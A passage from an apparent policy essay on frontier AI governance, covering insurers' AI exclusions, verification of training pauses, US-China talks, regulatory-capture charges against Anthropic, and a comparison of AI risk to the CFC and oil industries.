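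An insurer can act like a demanding buyer by refusing to cover a client that takes no precautions, but only if it is willing to sell that client a policy. Most insurers seem to prefer not to cover AI. LaPorte (2026), in *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?*, reports that American state regulators have approved over 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from standard liability policies. It will not be clear how many insurers will use the exclusions until customers renew their policies, and a lawyer interviewed in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) expects some to cover the risk for a higher premium. According to an undated Reinsurance News report, the investment bank Evercore ISI knew of no insurance that covers AI developers against lawsuits over their models.

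### What outsiders can verify

Anyone can read a company's safety framework, and any customer can test its released models. But only evaluators inside the company can see how it uses its models internally, and so far they see only what the company allows.

A halt to training should be easier to verify in principle, because training uses large data centres. According to research Akimitsu cites, computing power can be detected and quantified, unlike ideas or software. But an outside observer can't easily tell whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Anthropic's delay became public only when Amodei announced it, which suggests that rivals cannot count on noticing when a pause begins or ends. CFCs were easier for governments to monitor, since they could count the tonnes that a known group of factories produced.

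### Public alarm, likely laws and China

Frontier AI has had a visible event, the Hugging Face attack, and some laws on it are already in force. A federal limit on training is unlikely while Trump opposes it, so no developer needs to act now to get ahead of one. Smith & Wesson's rivals were in a similar position when they expected a president friendlier to gun makers.

Foreign rivals are few. By Akimitsu's count, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models of 2025 and American ones 68, so an agreement between two governments could cover about 90% of them. The talks are at an early stage:

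- In September the two governments agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.
- On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).
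- On 16 November the United States restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).
- On 19 November Xi Jinping asked Trump for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. The same day Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

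Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed humans should take part in any major military decision involving AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Nothing announced so far limits what either country's companies may train or release.

The ozone talks also started with a weak agreement, the 1985 Vienna Convention, which committed governments to cooperate on research but required no cuts. The Montreal Protocol followed two years later. But CFCs were a minor business that no government was racing to dominate. In AI, Bessent describes an American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, a view that makes it hard for the United States to offer China a joint slowdown.

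### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI already have a "duopoly" on the most advanced AI, so they could slow down without anyone's permission. If they insisted on their preferred regulation first, he would take that as proof that they were seeking regulatory capture. He also accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended so they could form a cartel.

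The charge doesn't come only from Trump's allies. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), in the liberal Washington Monthly, also calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Joe Lonsdale, an investor in Anthropic, warned that the rules could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). His criticism deserves some extra weight because he would profit from such an oligopoly.

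Sacks is correct that Anthropic needed no permission to delay its next model, and it asked for none. But if the two leading companies slowed down alone for long, the companies a few months behind would take their place. Any agreement among several companies to slow down raises an antitrust problem, as Responsible Care's members found when they wanted to punish each other. A government can solve this by supervising the talks or by setting the limit itself, and neither requires a general antitrust exemption.

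Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that audits burden small companies more because an audit costs about the same for any company. If an audit costs $5 million, that is 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and less than 0.01% for Anthropic. But the American state laws don't require audits of companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Amodei's June proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would likewise require testing only for models above a compute threshold, according to ypyl's *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026). Companies that have just crossed a threshold would bear the greatest burden, but training such a model can cost $100 million or more, so a $5 million audit would add at most about 5% to that cost.

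Townhall argues that Meta would suffer most, because of its open models. Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year and could easily pay for audits. A rule that lets the government block releases would be a greater risk to it.

Critics also doubt the evaluators' independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative reports that some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) describes the whole field of AI safety as a creature of Amodei and his associates. That is an exaggeration, but the ties are a good reason for the government, rather than the companies, to choose the evaluators. Amodei's plan for government-approved testers would partly achieve this.

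The theory of raising rivals' costs suggests a more precise test, which is whether each rule would cost rivals more than its sponsor:

| Rule | Who would bear the most |
|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Hardly anyone, since the leaders already do |
| Annual outside audit | Companies just above the threshold |
| Government power to block a release | Developers of open-weight models, who cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it |
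| Waiting period before a model helps to build its successor | Companies whose AI speeds up research most, probably including Anthropic |
| Liability for careless harm | Companies with the most customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic |

Townhall complained in September that Amodei had said nothing about liability, but he supported it in his November essay. The proposal as a whole does not look designed mainly to burden rivals. The power to block releases would help Anthropic compete with open models, though it also addresses a difference in risk, since a developer can switch off a dangerous service but not a model that people have downloaded. The charge that Anthropic is trying to burden rivals would be much stronger if Congress passed that power but dropped liability and the waiting period, and Anthropic still supported the bill.

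### Whether AI is more like CFCs or oil

Frontier AI resembles the CFC case if developers can remove the danger and keep the product. Aerosol makers replaced the propellant, and customers barely noticed. A model that refuses to help with biological weapons serves most paying customers just as well. A few companies could make the change, chips are scarce enough for governments to control, and each leading developer would object less to the cost if its rivals had to bear it too. The first company to show that safeguards work and customers stay could make it hard for others to claim that a strict rule is impossible, as DuPont did in 1988.

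AI resembles oil if the danger comes from the same abilities that customers pay for. A model that repairs software well can also attack it, as GLM-5.3 did with the Firefox fixes, and an agent that works for days without supervision is both more valuable and harder to control. Restraint would then mean selling less of what customers want, while cheaper suppliers are ready to step in and two governments regard output as a source of national power. Frameworks and evaluators would be like BP's repairs to leaking pipes, which were worthwhile and cheap but left the main source of harm growing.

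CFCs seem the better comparison for biological weapons, because few paying customers need that knowledge, and oil seems the better one for autonomous agents, where much of the commercial growth is. Companies could still prove the oil comparison wrong by building agents that are both capable and obedient, which customers would pay for. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that it did not have such an agent ready in September.
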